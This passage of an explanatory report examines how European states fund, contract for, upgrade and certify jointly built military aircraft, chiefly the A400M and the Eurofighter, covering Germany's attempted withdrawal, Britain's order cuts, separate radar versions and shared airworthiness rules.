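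The delay also cost the customers money outside the contract. The National Audit Office reported that Britain had spent £787 million on air transport and refuelling, partly to make up for the late A400Ms and partly to meet the needs of operations in Afghanistan. The money went on keeping old aircraft flying and on extra aircraft, including two C-17s.

### Did the fixed price protect the states?

A fixed price protects customers only if they are willing to enforce it. The A400M contract gave the states penalties and a right to cancel, but they did not fully use either. Enforcing both might have left them without the aircraft and damaged the company they relied on for other military equipment. EADS also knew this, so although the contract assigned the risk to the manufacturer, the states arguably still carried it in practice.

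But the fixed price still gave the states a strong starting point for the negotiation. EADS accepted €4.2 billion of the overrun, and the price of each aircraft rose by only about 10 per cent. A cap on losses like the one in the Eurofighter development contracts would have left the governments with most of the bill. They also got the aircraft, and Auban and colleagues point out that ten years from contract to first delivery was quick for a military project of this size.

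They also think the states, for once, negotiated terms that were too favourable to themselves. Because the contractor could not meet the price or the timetable, it had every reason to hope that the governments would eventually relent. If the states had agreed in 2003 to a higher price and later delivery, they might have paid little more than they did in the end, and their air forces could have planned for the later date. But Germany was already short of money for the aircraft and Britain was pressing for early delivery, so a more realistic offer might have driven one of them out of the programme.

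Masseret and Gautier would have kept parts of the commercial approach, including the penalties for late delivery and for states that withdraw, but had the two sides study the risks together before signing, with the customers paying if necessary. The $500 million programme that nobody funded would have cost less than a tenth of the eventual overrun. Airbus Military blamed the lack of early studies for later problems with the wing, the tailplane and the weight. The company had an interest in saying so, but early design work should find problems of this kind.

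They also wanted the customer and the contractor to be able to adjust the specifications as they learned what was feasible. For example, an air force might give up a navigation function that would take years to develop in return for something more useful. This would bring back some of the government involvement that the commercial approach was meant to remove, and a contractor could again blame its delays on the customer's changes.

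Someone on the customers' side would then have to make such decisions quickly. The senators suggested giving OCCAR more power of its own, or choosing one or two lead states. They cited the Meteor air-to-air missile, for which the British procurement agency signed the contract in 2002 on behalf of six countries. On the A400M, Britain wanted the aircraft soon and Germany wanted it cheap, so each would probably have made different concessions to the manufacturer as lead state.

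## Parliaments, budgets and order cuts

Joint aircraft programmes run for decades, but parliaments fund them one year at a time. In November 1989, a year after NEFMA had signed the Eurofighter development contracts, Germany's Social Democrats tried to cut the aircraft's entire 700 million marks from the next budget. Their motion, the Bundestag's *Änderungsantrag der Fraktion der SPD* (1989), called the fighter unaffordable. The governing parties had the votes to keep the money. If they had lost, Germany would still have owed its share under the contracts, with no budget to pay it.

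### How Germany and Britain approve the money

Germany's parliament votes on large individual contracts as well as the yearly budget. The finance ministry submits every defence contract worth more than €25 million to the Bundestag's budget committee, including orders under existing framework agreements. One committee agenda, the Bundestag's *Tagesordnung 21. und 22. Sitzung*, includes an item for 115 mobile field kitchens. The contract can follow quickly once the committee agrees. According to Europäische Sicherheit & Technik's *Ab 2024 erhält die Bundeswehr bis zu 82 leichte Kampfhubschrauber H145M* (2023), a proposal for up to 82 light attack helicopters went to the committee on 13 December 2023, and the procurement office signed with Airbus the next day.

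Großwald's *Germany's Defence Procurement* (2026) counts 68 decisions by the Bundestag's budget committee on these proposals this year, with 38 more planned. The committee can also set conditions. In February it capped combat drone contracts at €1 billion each (Table.Media, *Bundestag’s Budget Committee approves combat drone procurement and sets contract limits*, 2026), and any further orders will need its approval.

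Britain's Parliament votes each year on the Ministry of Defence's total spending, not on individual contracts. The ministry approves each project itself, at a point it calls the main investment decision. Members of Parliament examine particular projects mainly afterwards, through the National Audit Office and the Public Accounts Committee, which questions officials about the auditors' findings.

The yearly limit can still disrupt a long project, because a ministry about to exceed it may delay or shrink an order. In 2008 Britain slowed the construction of two aircraft carriers to save money in the short term. According to the National Audit Office's *The Major Projects Report 2010* (2010), this would add £1.56 billion to their cost. The carriers were a national project, but when a ministry slows a joint one, its partner countries may also have to pay.

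### Germany tries to leave

On 30 June 1992 the governing parties in the Bundestag backed defence minister Volker Rühe's decision not to buy the Eurofighter. The Cold War was over, and he wanted a cheaper aircraft. Six days later he told his British counterpart, Malcolm Rifkind, that Germany would not take part in production and wanted to develop a completely new fighter.

Rifkind replied in the House of Commons that the partners had already spent seven years and £5 billion, and that the smaller aircraft Rühe proposed would need a new airframe, engine and equipment (Hansard (1992)). He said it could arrive up to eight years later and cost at least 20 per cent more. Rifkind had a programme to defend, so his estimates may be high, but starting again would certainly have wasted much of the earlier work. He accepted that Germany had a legal right to stay out of production, though it would still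 owe another £1 billion for development.

The German government gave its own figures that November, in a reply to the Social Democrats printed in the Bundestag's *Beendigung des Rüstungsvorhabens Jäger 90* (1992). It had budgeted 6,538 million marks for development and had already committed 6,223 million of that by contract. A state could leave development by giving Eurofighter nine months' notice and Eurojet ten, but it had to cover the resulting costs up to the limit of its remaining obligations.

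Therefore, only 315 million marks, about 5 per cent of the development budget, was clearly still uncommitted. In the worst case, Germany would have paid the rest without getting an aircraft. The bill might have been lower, because Germany would have owed only the costs caused by its departure, and the governments and firms would have had to negotiate the details.

The clause was severe because the partners needed protection. If Germany had stopped paying its third of the development cost, the other three would each have had to pay about 50% more.

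The German government told the Bundestag that it had no obligations beyond development, so it could refuse to buy any production aircraft without breaking a contract. Rühe could use this to demand a cheaper aircraft. In August the four defence ministers asked industry to look for savings and their chiefs of staff to reconsider the military requirements. On 10 December the ministers agreed to keep the aircraft but change the programme.

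The redesign was much more modest than the new fighter Rühe had asked for. According to Hansard (1993), the main performance requirements would not change, and each state could decide how far to accept cheaper equipment. The partners also slowed development. In April 1993 their senior officials confirmed that they wanted to cut the purchase price by up to 30 per cent, according to another government reply, the Bundestag's *Stand der Projektumsteuerung und Kostenkontrolle beim „Neuen Europäischen Jagdflugzeug“* (1993).

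It is hard to tell how much the exit costs influenced Germany, because Rühe also had no alternative ready and Rifkind warned that Germany might eventually have to buy the Eurofighter from its former partners at a higher price. But a minister who wanted to save money had much more to gain from threatening not to buy the aircraft than from leaving development.

### Waiting for the Bundestag

The ministers had planned to sign a revised MoU in the second half of 1993 but could not do so until 1995. In the meantime, the 1988 contracts stayed in force, although the companies did no work that conflicted with the new specification.

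By the spring of 1995, the signing was being delayed because the Bundestag had not approved Germany's funding. The German defence ministry had agreed to pay industry 375 million marks to cover Rühe's changes, but FlightGlobal reported that the Bundestag's budget committee had twice refused to approve the money. Some members wanted explanations after the federal audit office criticised the programme. The partners had hoped to sign on 19 May, but Barrie reported that the German objections had prevented this. The Bundestag approved the money on 28 June, which allowed all four states to sign (Hansard (1995)).

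The other governments could not go ahead separately, because they needed the MoU before they could begin investing in production and still had to settle how to divide that work. Germany also could not simply spread its own payments over more years, because the partners had divided the work down to individual pieces of equipment and their firms had to keep to the same schedule. Britain and Italy wanted their first aircraft in 2000, and the German government acknowledged that this date affected how quickly everyone had to pay.

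The committee had reasons to be sceptical. In 1993 the government had told the Bundestag that it would reject most of industry's claims for the cost of slowing the programme, because the firms' own delays had already slowed it. It had also admitted that the 1988 contract did not require continuous comparison of costs and progress. The new development contract tied payments to milestones, according to Jeziorski, so the long renegotiation at least improved the contract.

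Germany's partners soon had to wait again. In 1997 Rühe said that nobody could rule out cancellation, and FlightGlobal reported that the decision depended on the 1998 budget. The Bonn research institute BICC expected Britain to continue alone if necessary, while Spain's participation depended on its budget and the price. On 7 October the German cabinet approved 180 aircraft for 23 billion marks, not including weapons or maintenance. Jungle World's *Top Gun* (1997) reported that the federal audit office expected a total of 30 to 33 billion. The governing parties then approved the money in the Bundestag's budget debate, according to Kleinert's *Rühe kriegt ihn doch hoch* (1997).

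### Tranches and the financial ceiling

The governments divided the 620 aircraft in the 1998 MoU into three tranches and signed the production contracts in 1998, 2004 and 2009, so no parliament had to fund the whole fleet at once.

The Eurofighter states had promised to buy aircraft from all three tranches, up to an agreed financial ceiling. They therefore had much less freedom than the tranches might suggest to buy the first batch, see how it performed and decide whether they wanted another. A joint contract with industry also reflected the promise, which gave it more force than an MoU usually has.

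According to the National Audit Office, a partner that unilaterally announced a cut in Tranche 3 could owe the others their additional costs, again up to the ceiling. These costs would probably be large and would include the effects on their industries. The British ministry believed some of its partners did not want all their aircraft, or did not want Tranche 3 at all. But the first government to say so risked having to compensate the rest, so each had a reason to wait for another to speak first.

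The ceiling also limited the commitment, which later helped Britain. The ceiling was a sum of money, so a government could reach it before receiving all its aircraft if the early ones cost more than expected.

### How Britain went from 232 aircraft to 160

By 2004 the first two tranches had cost Britain so much that the remaining budget could not pay for its 88 Tranche 3 aircraft, and the Ministry of Defence did not need all of them. It removed the remaining £978 million from its budget, although it expected significant costs whatever it did.

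The Public Accounts Committee strongly criticised this decision in the UK Parliament's *MPs report on Ministry of Defence major projects 2010* (2011). It said the ministry had known about its contractual obligations but had made the "highly optimistic assumption" that its partners would also want to drop the last tranche. The ministry was partly right, since even with the 2009 contract the four states were well short of 620 aircraft. But the partners did not cancel Tranche 3 altogether. Under that contract, the four states ordered 112 aircraft and 241 engines for €9 billion, according to Avionews' *9 billion euro contract for 112 Eurofighter Typhoons signed*.

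The committee returned to the subject two months later, in the UK Parliament's *Public Accounts Committee reports on the Typhoon project* (2011). It found that the ministry could not adequately explain why it had cancelled the third phase in 2004 and reinstated it in 2009 at a cost of £2.7 billion. That sum was new money for the whole Typhoon programme, including the 16 extra aircraft Britain bought, so dividing it by 16 does not give a meaningful price per aircraft. It is also not simply the cost of changing course, because the £978 million removed in 2004 would not have paid for the full order.

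Export sales helped reduce the British fleet further. In September 2007 Saudi Arabia agreed to buy 72 Typhoons, and Britain let the Saudis have 24 of its own Tranche 2 aircraft. Britain then ordered 24 replacements in Tranche 3, along with the 16 extra aircraft, but did not order the final 48.

| | Aircraft |
|---|---|
| British commitment in 1998 | 232 |
| Tranche 2 aircraft diverted to Saudi Arabia | −24 |
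| Tranche 3 aircraft Britain did not order | −48 |
| Aircraft for the RAF | 160 |

Britain contracted for 184 aircraft but kept only 160. The 24 sold to Saudi Arabia made up a third of the cut and did not reduce the factories' orders. FlightGlobal wrote that Britain intended to renege on its commitment to the other 48. The ministry believed it had met its outstanding financial obligations because the 16 extra aircraft brought its spending up to the ceiling.

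The RAF's need for the extra aircraft is less clear. The ministry said the aircraft met operational requirements, but the committee called their benefit to the armed services questionable. By 2011 the ministry planned to retire its 53 oldest Typhoons by 2019, only four years after it expected to receive the last new one.

Parliament had trouble following these costs while the ministry could still change its plans. FlightGlobal's *The UK MoD fared better than usual in this year’s NAO report* reports that the National Audit Office left new Typhoon cost figures out of one of its annual reports because publishing them might have weakened the ministry's position in the Tranche 3 negotiations. That was a fair commercial reason, but the omission meant that members could not openly debate the cost of the largest British defence purchase.

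The committee blamed a habit of "balancing the books in the short-term". *House of Commons Report reignites concerns over Typhoon Project*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, replied that the committee would complain the loudest if a ministry stopped doing so. Both points are reasonable. A ministry has to stay within the limit that Parliament sets, but it is still bound by any contractual obligation it removes from its budget.

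### The German A400Ms

Germany also tried to resell aircraft, with less success. The 2011 renegotiation cut its firm order from 60 A400Ms to 53. Germany then hoped to sell some of the 53 to another country, but its own air force ended up with all of them.

Resale may have been harder for Germany than for Britain because German A400Ms would have competed with the manufacturer's own exports. Britain's 24 Typhoons were part of a larger sale that also brought the manufacturer new orders. Germany had to find a separate buyer while the A400M's manufacturer was also looking for export customers. The customer states had an interest in those exports too, because the income was supposed to repay their advance, and a buyer who took a German aircraft instead of a new one would have reduced it.

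### Is it good to be locked in?

Obligations to the other partners helped keep the Eurofighter programme going when Germany wanted to leave. Britain's Nimrod MRA4 patrol aircraft was a national project, so no partner government could demand compensation when Britain gave it up. The Ministry of Defence cut the order from 21 aircraft to nine, then cancelled it in 2010 after spending £3.6 billion. The comparison is imperfect because the Nimrod was more than nine years late and not yet in service, whereas the RAF was already flying Typhoons.

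The programme's survival has also turned out to be useful to Germany. In October 2025 the Bundestag's budget committee approved another 20 Eurofighters for €3.75 billion, with deliveries from 2031 to 2034, according to Army Recognition's *Germany Approves €3.75 B Eurofighter Tranche 5 Fighter Jet Buy* (2025). Germany could not have ordered them if the programme had collapsed in 1992. Nobody could have predicted the order then, although Rifkind argued that governments should not assume a peaceful Europe for the next thirty years.

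On the other hand, a government can spend money on aircraft it no longer wants, leaving less for other equipment. Britain had to find savings elsewhere to pay for its 2009 commitment. Even without a penalty, cutting an order also saves proportionally less than the size of the cut, because the development money is already spent. When Britain reduced its order for Wildcat helicopters by 23 per cent, it saved only 12 per cent of the project's cost.

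The case for binding states is much stronger during development than during production. If a large partner leaves before the aircraft is ready, the others may have to pay far more or abandon the work. If it drops 40 aircraft from a production run of several hundred, the others can still buy the aircraft, though they lose some work and pay a higher price. They can estimate this loss in advance.

Governments could therefore agree in advance on a fixed charge for each aircraft that a state drops, instead of negotiating a liability later. In 2004 Britain could then have compared the charge with the price of the aircraft and told its partners openly what it wanted. The charge would be hard to set. If it were too low, governments could exaggerate their orders to win more work and then cancel them cheaply, but if it were too high, they would again buy aircraft they did not need.

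## Upgrades and national versions of the Eurofighter

Air forces fly a fighter for decades and keep changing it. Any change to the common Eurofighter needs the consent of all four partner states, but a state that does not want to wait can pay for its own version. Britain did this in 2004 for a ground-attack version. Since then, the partners have chosen different radars, and Germany has ordered a version for electronic warfare.

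### How four states agree on an upgrade

According to FlightGlobal's *Availability of targeting pod and precision-guided munitions to be accelerated*, the four states ordered 236 Tranche 2 aircraft in December 2004 on condition that they could attack ground targets as well as other aircraft. Eurofighter then had to find a design and a price that all four would accept, and its chief executive, Aloysius Rauen, said it had needed "to find a compromise". In 2005 he hoped to finish negotiating by the end of the year, so that the air forces could make precision strikes from early 2008.

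The contract, known as Change Proposal 210, was not signed until March 2007. It was worth €1.2 billion and added communications, targeting equipment and weapons to the Tranche 2 aircraft. All four countries had to approve it first, and FlightGlobal's *The Change Proposal 210 upgrade comes at a vital time* reports that their approval procedures moved at different speeds, which delayed the signature by several months.

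A common upgrade can support different weapons for different air forces. For the next phase, Eurofighter planned to add two cruise missiles, Storm Shadow and Taurus, according to FlightGlobal's *Package includes redesigned software to enable integration of new weapons*. States that preferred different missiles could then support the same package. Eurofighter meant to start work on its proposals in the second half of 2007, but by 2011 the states had agreed to this phase only in principle, and Britain did not expect to have Storm Shadow on its Typhoons until 2018.

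### Where the seven years went

In 2011 the National Audit Office found that some key upgrades had taken up to seven years to agree and deliver. It compared the joint ground-attack upgrade for Tranche 2 with the one Britain had bought alone for its Tranche 1 aircraft. The table adds the contract dates.

| | Britain alone, Tranche 1 | Four states, Tranche 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First request to industry | June 2004 | April 2005 |
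| Contract signed | July 2006 | March 2007 |
| Ready for use | July 2008 | From June 2012 (forecast in 2011) |
| Cost to Britain | £119 million | £445 million, without the weapons |

Both upgrades took about two years from first request to contract, so Britain saved little time at that stage by acting alone. It saved much more afterwards, because its own upgrade was ready two years after signature, while the joint one took more than five. The joint upgrade took longer partly because it was more ambitious, with a newer guided bomb and a new pilot interface, but the states also had to agree on the use of test aircraft and equipment. The dates alone don't show how much of the extra time came from working jointly and how much from the extra work.

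The British ministry wanted to halve the cost and time of future upgrades, mainly through smaller packages and fewer contracts. An upgrade that NETMA and Eurofighter agreed in August 2021 fits this approach. It cost close to €300 million, a quarter of the price of Change Proposal 210. Eurofighter presented it as a common baseline for aircraft with old and new radars.

Larger changes are still slow. The consortium's mid-life upgrade, Long Term Evolution, is supposed to keep the aircraft useful beyond 2060. NETMA awarded the first study contracts in 2019, and Janes reports that the first technology contracts followed five years later and would begin three more years of work. The technology would therefore take about eight years to mature. This gives little reason to think the ministry has reached its target, though it does not prove that the reforms failed, because a mid-life upgrade is much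 harder than adding a bomb.

### Ground attack for the RAF

Britain acted alone in 2004 because it needed to replace the Jaguar, an older ground-attack aircraft it had decided to retire. Of the £119 million it spent, £85 million went on integrating the new equipment and £34 million on hardware it could reuse on other aircraft.

Britain was paying for a national change, but it still relied on work the partners had done together. Defense Industry Daily reports that Britain planned to buy its first 20 targeting pods, which guide the bombs, from a single supplier for about £15 million. It could skip a new competition because NETMA and Eurofighter GmbH had already assessed the candidates for all four states in 2000. The same two organisations signed the contract to fit the pods and bombs to the RAF's aircraft, according to Eurofighter (2006).

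This also made it easier for the other countries to benefit. The upgrade went first into Block 5, the last version of the Tranche 1 aircraft, and Britain planned to bring its older aircraft up to the same standard. Spain received its first Block 5 aircraft in 2007. FlightGlobal describes late Tranche 1 aircraft in general, not just British ones, as equipped to drop laser-guided bombs.

The RAF declared the upgrade ready in July 2008 but soon had little need for it. In 2009 the ministry decided to retire another fighter, the Tornado F3, early to save money, so it prioritised air defence over ground attack for the Typhoons. By 2011 only eight of the RAF's 48 Typhoon pilots could carry out ground attacks. The Public Accounts Committee (2011) found that the ministry could not show a thorough cost-benefit analysis for buying the upgrade or for leaving it unused. Britain had avoided waiting for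 its partners, but it lost much of that advantage by changing its own plans.

### Three new radars

The Eurofighter's original radar scans the sky by moving its antenna. Newer fighters use electronically scanned radars, which steer the beam without moving the antenna and can find and track targets faster. Defense Industry Daily's *Eurofighter's Future* reported that industry was developing such a radar for delivery in 2015, apparently without a contract framework.

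Eurofighter customers have since chosen three related radar designs. According to The Aviationist's *RAF Typhoon radar contract awarded* (2026), Kuwait and Qatar use the Mk0, Germany and Spain plan to use the Mk1, and Britain is buying the Mk2, which has more refined electronic warfare functions. Hensoldt of Germany and Indra of Spain lead work on the Mk1, according to TurDef's *Luftwaffe Eurofighter unveiling revives tranche debate*, while BAE Systems and Leonardo UK lead the Mk2. In the 1980s, Britain and Germany spent years arguing over whose firm would lead the common radar. This time each could back its own industry, but that meant developing two radars.

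David Williams, then the British defence ministry's top civil servant, explained Britain's choice of the Mk2 to Parliament in *Typhoon Phase 4 Enhancement and European Common Radar System Mark 2 Programme* (2022). He wrote that tests had shown the Mk0 and Mk1 could not meet Britain's key requirements, and that the Mk2 cost less than the other Typhoon radars and could do much more. He added that the programme would support more than 1,300 British jobs and preserve skills for the next fighter. Williams was defending a decision his ministry had already made, however, and Germany and Spain evidently judged the Mk1 good enough.

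Britain pays for the Mk2 radar and directs its development, but it works within NETMA's contractual framework and to technical standards that the four states have agreed. In 2021 the ministry set up a joint project office with industry to get better information on progress. In July 2022 Britain awarded BAE Systems a £2.35 billion contract to integrate the radar (Jennings, 2022, *Farnborough 2022*). The radar is part of a wider set of changes called Phase 4 Enhancement. Airbus' *Security assurance for Germany and Europe* dates the first contracts for these changes to June 2024, almost two years after Britain's radar contract.

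Even so, the RAF is still waiting for the radar, which the ministry originally expected in service in the mid-2020s and now expects around the end of the decade. Going alone let Britain avoid negotiating a common design, but it still had to develop and test a difficult piece of equipment.

At least one partner, Italy, seems likely to join. *UK awards contract for ECRS Mk2 radar production* (Knowles, 2026) reports that Italy will use the Mk2 on its 24 new Eurofighters. On the same day, The Aviationist called the RAF the only confirmed customer and Italy a probable one because of Leonardo's involvement. Italy would be buying the radar from a British subsidiary of Leonardo, its own national firm.

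It is harder to establish who holds the design rights to the Mk2 radar. Williams does not say, although he expected Britain to benefit from exporting it. Leonardo UK has the engineers and the factories, so a state that wants the radar will probably have to buy it from that company, whoever owns the design. The design rights matter more to a government that wants to modify the radar itself or have its own industry build it.

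### Germany's electronic warfare version

On 15 October 2025 Germany ordered the Eurofighter EK (*Elektronischer Kampf*, "electronic combat"), a version that is supposed to jam or destroy enemy air defences. Jennings reports in *Germany signs for additional Eurofighters, Eurofighter EK upgrade* that a week earlier the Bundestag's budget committee had valued the upgrade at €1.21 billion, not including the 20 new aircraft in the same order. The equipment will go into these aircraft and some others.

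Germany is paying, but NETMA and the Eurofighter consortium are again parties to the contract. Defense Industry Daily's *UK’s Eurofighters Fly To Availability-Based Contracting* says that states generally develop their own upgrades and then offer them to the other customers. Germany could offer the EK to them too, but a partner would need a use for such a specialised aircraft.

Germany may also be the first to use an upgrade that the consortium is developing jointly. NETMA and Eurofighter recently agreed to develop, test and certify an aerodynamic modification kit, which should make the aircraft more agile and new weapons quicker to add. Jennings notes in *Eurofighter, NETMA formally launch Aerodynamic Modification Kit* that no customer has yet committed to fitting it and that the announcement gave no price or timetable. Because the announcement mentioned anti-radar missiles, he thinks Germany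 may want the kit for the EK.

This approach separates the decision to develop a change from the decision to buy it. Once the kit is certified, each air force can choose whether to install it and does not have to wait for the others to do so. But if only Germany installs it, the development cost will be spread over few aircraft.

### New aircraft for three of the four

Germany, Italy and Spain are also buying new Eurofighters. Breaking Defense (2026) noted in January that Britain was the only partner that had not done so.

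| State | Recent orders | Electronically scanned radar |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 38 aircraft in 2020 and 20 in 2025 | Mk1 |
| Spain | A first batch in 2022 and 25 more in 2024 | Mk1 |
| Italy | Up to 24 | Mk2, according to Knowles |
| United Kingdom | None | Mk2, for 40 existing aircraft |

The first of Germany's 38 new Eurofighters flew on 14 July 2026, about six years after the order. Germany expects the last by 2030 and will use the new aircraft to replace its Tranche 1 fleet, according to Portfolio's *Bevásárol a NATO egyik legerősebb hatalma* (2026). Italy will also replace its Tranche 1 Eurofighters with new aircraft. OKDIARIO's *Reino Unido, Alemania, Italia y España aumentan al mismo tiempo sus propios* gives the size of the latest Spanish order.

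In 2021 Britain decided that most of its remaining 30 Tranche 1 aircraft would leave service by 2025 instead of 2030, and it has chosen not to replace them. They still had almost 60 per cent of their airframe life left on average, according to *Aviation Procurement*, a 2023 report by the House of Commons Defence Committee. The Ministry of Defence argued that the aircraft risked becoming obsolete and that it could not keep them relevant against modern threats. The committee wanted the ministry to consider storing them as a reserve, because the RAF had none.

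That leaves Britain with 107 aircraft. In January 2026 it signed a £453.5 million production contract that will equip all 40 of its Tranche 3 aircraft with new radars, two of which are rebuilt test sets. Calibre Defence's *BAE finally on contract for Typhoon ECRS Mk 2 radar upgrade* (2026) says the other 67 will keep their old radars and stay in service until at least 2040, but Knowles reports that the ministry has not yet decided. Either way, the RAF will operate two radar types for some years.

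### What separate versions cost

Different radars need different spare parts, which makes sharing harder. An air force can borrow a common part from a partner, but the RAF may be unable to use a German Mk1 component. Supply was already poor when the fleets were more alike. When Britain ordered spares for Typhoons going to the Falkland Islands in 2009, suppliers delivered 70 per cent on time and 18 per cent late, and the remaining 12 per cent had not arrived by August 2010. The contract had no penalties for late delivery. Even with better contracts, more versions would make it harder to keep enough of each part.

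The effect on software and testing is probably larger. A missile that relies on the radar for targeting has to work with every radar its users carry, and there are now four, the old one and three new designs. The joint 2021 package included work to make the Meteor air-to-air missile compatible with electronically scanned radars as well as the old type. Agreed standards reduce such work, but each later weapon could still need it for several radars, and engineers would have to check that a software change for one radar had not caused problems with another.

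The engine has stayed much more uniform. EUROJET will supply 52 engines for Germany's 20 new aircraft, with modules from all four partner firms and final assembly by MTU in Germany (EUROJET, 2025). The air forces can therefore share many expensive parts even if their radars differ.

Separate versions are most useful when one air force has an urgent need and the change is small. BAE Systems began studying cheap guided rockets for the Typhoon at the end of 2025 and had demonstrated one against a ground target by the following summer, according to a trade report on the Doppeladler forum page *Das Eurofighter Typhoon Programm*. Its engineers then worked on using the rockets against small attack drones, which are harder to track. Such a rocket can be useful even if only one air force carries it, but a state with its own radar has to pay extra whenever it adds a weapon or changes the software.

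## Certifying one aircraft as safe to fly in several states

Every new type of aircraft, and every major change to one, needs airworthiness certification, an authority's formal finding that the type is safe to fly within stated limits. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies airliners for the whole European Union, but military aircraft are exempt from its rules. According to the European Defence Agency's brochure *Military Airworthiness*, the reason for this exemption is national sovereignty. Each government writes the rules for its own military aircraft and is responsible for their safety.

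When several states buy the same aircraft, their authorities may judge the same evidence several times, by different rules. One authority may clear a weapon that another wants to test further, or let its aircraft keep flying after an accident while another grounds its fleet. Partners try to agree on common requirements, but Zimmer's *Musterzulassung von militärischen Luftfahrzeugen in Deutschland* notes that they have to repeat or adapt this work for each new programme. Zimmer works for Airbus, which has to satisfy these authorities.

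### What a military authority checks

The authority and the manufacturer first agree on a certification basis, the set of safety requirements that the design must meet. The authority then audits the manufacturer's design organisation, reviews its evidence and permits test flights within limits. If the design meets the requirements, the authority issues a military type certificate. It also audits the factory and checks each finished aircraft against the approved design before giving it a certificate of airworthiness.

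A military customer also needs to know whether the aircraft can do its job, and a separate process called qualification checks this. *Harmonising and standardising military airworthiness in Europe* (Pittini and Kourousis, 2024) uses a tanker as an example. Certification covers whether it can refuel another aircraft safely, and qualification covers whether it can deliver at least 100 litres of fuel a minute. The two processes overlap. For example, a bomb's accuracy is mostly a matter of qualification, but the bomb also has to fall clear of the aircraft that drops it, which is a matter of certification.

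National authorities have different priorities, partly because they have had different accidents. Germany's emphasis on certifying aircraft types goes back to dozens of fatal crashes of the F-104 Starfighter in the 1960s and 1970s. Britain set up its Military Aviation Authority in 2010, after an inquiry into the loss of a Nimrod over Afghanistan found systemic failings in how officials and industry had designed and certified a series of modifications to the aircraft.

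### The Eurofighter's common acceptance and national releases

The Eurofighter was due to enter service in June 2002. A year later, the four states' armaments directors met to decide whether it was ready. Stewart Penney of *Flight International* reported that they still had to accept the results of electromagnetic trials and settle questions about lightning tests, the latest radar standard and badly built tail fins. NETMA's review in late May had apparently found nothing likely to stop the directors from approving the aircraft.

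The four states granted type acceptance on 30 June 2003. Penney defines this as formal acknowledgement that the aircraft meets its specification and is safe to fly, so it covered both qualification and certification. But ordinary squadron pilots could not start flying it immediately. In Britain, according to the defence secretary, Geoffrey Hoon (2003), officials still had to confirm the safety limits for initial flying. BAE Systems' instructors would then begin training, and RAF test pilots would make their own final assessment before the RAF started converting its other pilots to the aircraft.

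Italy had to do more than its partners because Italian law required it to certify the aircraft separately. Germany and Britain received their first aircraft immediately, while Italy and Spain expected theirs later in the year. The joint decision saved the partners from arguing again over whether Eurofighter had met the contract, but each still decided when its own pilots could fly the aircraft.

It also applied only to the aircraft as it was then. NETMA later granted a new type acceptance for the Block 5 aircraft, according to DefenceTalk's *Type Acceptance for Block 5 Standard Eurofighter Typhoon*. Until 2016, any change to the design or its operating limits needed a four-nation agreement on certification, according to ADS's *Eurofighter and NETMA streamline Type and Airworthiness Certification process* (2016).

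Certification could involve a lot of work, as it did in Germany. Germany certified the Eurofighter under an older procedure in which licensed government inspectors examine the design and the manufacturer only supplies the evidence. Zimmer complains of countless interim approvals during development, such as those for specifications, test plans and stages of software work.

### The A400M's civil certificate

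The A400M states had EASA examine much of the design first. A transport aircraft has much in common with an airliner, and Airbus Military called the A400M the first large military transport designed and certified to civil standards from the start. EASA certified the engine in May 2011, after the trouble with its software, and the propellers in March 2012. It then issued a restricted certificate for the whole aircraft, according to EASA's *The Agency grants initial type certificate to Airbus Military for the A400M*. Full civil certification followed in March 2013.

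EASA applied its ordinary requirements for large aeroplanes to the A400M, with added conditions for the design. Pittini and Kourousis write that EASA even considered airdrops and air-to-air refuelling when it assessed safety and structural loads. They doubt that this approach would work for a fighter, because the evidence would include far more classified information. The A400M had no weapons installed, so the few cases that needed security clearance could be handled individually.

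A joint Certification and Qualification Committee assessed the military side of the A400M. It had one member from each of the seven customer states, and an engineer from the French procurement agency, the DGA, chaired it. Theatrum Belli's *Certification militaire de l’A400M* reports that the committee checked military safety and performance with the help of 15 working groups. AIN's *A400M Gets Military Ticket, but French Still Not Satisfied* (2013) mentions avionics, electronic warfare and human factors among the groups' subjects.

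The committee could only recommend certification. It did so on 19 July 2013, and Airbus Military received the French military type certificate five days later, according to DefenceTalk's *Airbus Military A400M achieves first military standard acceptance*.

| Decision | Who makes it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Civil type certificate | EASA | The design meets civil safety requirements |
| Joint recommendation | Committee of the seven states | The military functions are safe and perform as required |
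| Military type certificate | National authority | The state accepts the design as safe |
| Type acceptance | OCCAR | The design meets the contract |
| Approval and acceptance of one aircraft | National authorities | The aircraft matches the design and the air force can take it |

The seven states could share the committee's technical work without giving up the final decision. But the DGA, the French procurement agency, chaired the committee, issued the French type certificate and accepted aircraft for the French air force. An agency that has waited years for an aircraft has a reason to want it certified. The other six members and EASA were therefore useful as outside reviewers, even if they looked at much of the same evidence.

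### Common rules that each state adopts for itself

Experience with the Eurofighter and the Tiger helicopter led European governments to seek a more lasting solution. In 2008 they asked the European Defence Agency to set up a forum of their military airworthiness authorities. The forum adapted EASA's civil rules into the European Military Airworthiness Requirements, or EMARs. EMAR 21 covers certifying aircraft and approving the companies that design and build them. Other parts cover maintenance, licences and training.

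Each state decides whether to adopt the EMARs, which are not law. Britain adopted EMAR 21 and two of the maintenance parts but rejected the parts on licences and training because it did not expect enough benefit. EMAR 21 lets an approved company examine its own design, but German law had treated that examination as an act of state. Parliament had to amend the aviation law in 2016 to let the defence ministry delegate it. The ministry did not issue the detailed regulation until 2019 and relied on internal instructions in the meantime.

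Authorities that share procedures can also use different technical standards. Zimmer writes that the forum wanted a single set of military certification specifications but never achieved one. Instead, it produced a handbook that lists American and European standards against common criteria, which each authority uses to put together a certification basis for its project. Authorities still interpret the EMARs differently, though the Dutch defence minister called them "our shared language" at the forum's 2025 conference (European Defence Agency, *EDA Military Airworthiness Conference 2025*, 2025).

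### What one authority accepts from another

Under mutual recognition, an authority examines how a foreign authority operates and can then use its approvals or evidence instead of repeating the work. The four Eurofighter states tried this with one another in 2015. Each authority answered a questionnaire about its powers and methods, such as whether it could register aircraft, and the others studied the answers. Inspection teams then spent three days at each authority, mostly watching detailed presentations, according to the British account, *Italian, German, Spanish and UK MAAs conduct Recognition* (2016).

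The visitors to Britain were particularly interested in officials who certified minor modifications for the authority but also worked for the organisation that bought the aircraft. They asked how the authority kept the two roles from conflicting. This is a good argument for foreign inspectors, who are more likely to question an arrangement that local officials take for granted.

On 28 January 2016 the four authorities signed certificates recognising one another's competence in airworthiness assurance, certification and the approval of design organisations. NETMA and Eurofighter then agreed to let the partner companies do some of the certification work themselves. Approved companies could classify changes and repairs as major or minor, and approve the minor ones. *Benefits of Mutual Recognition in support of the Typhoon programme* (Robinson, 2016) reports that NETMA had originally proposed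 adopting EMAR 21 in full, but the task force working on the problem chose this narrower reform.

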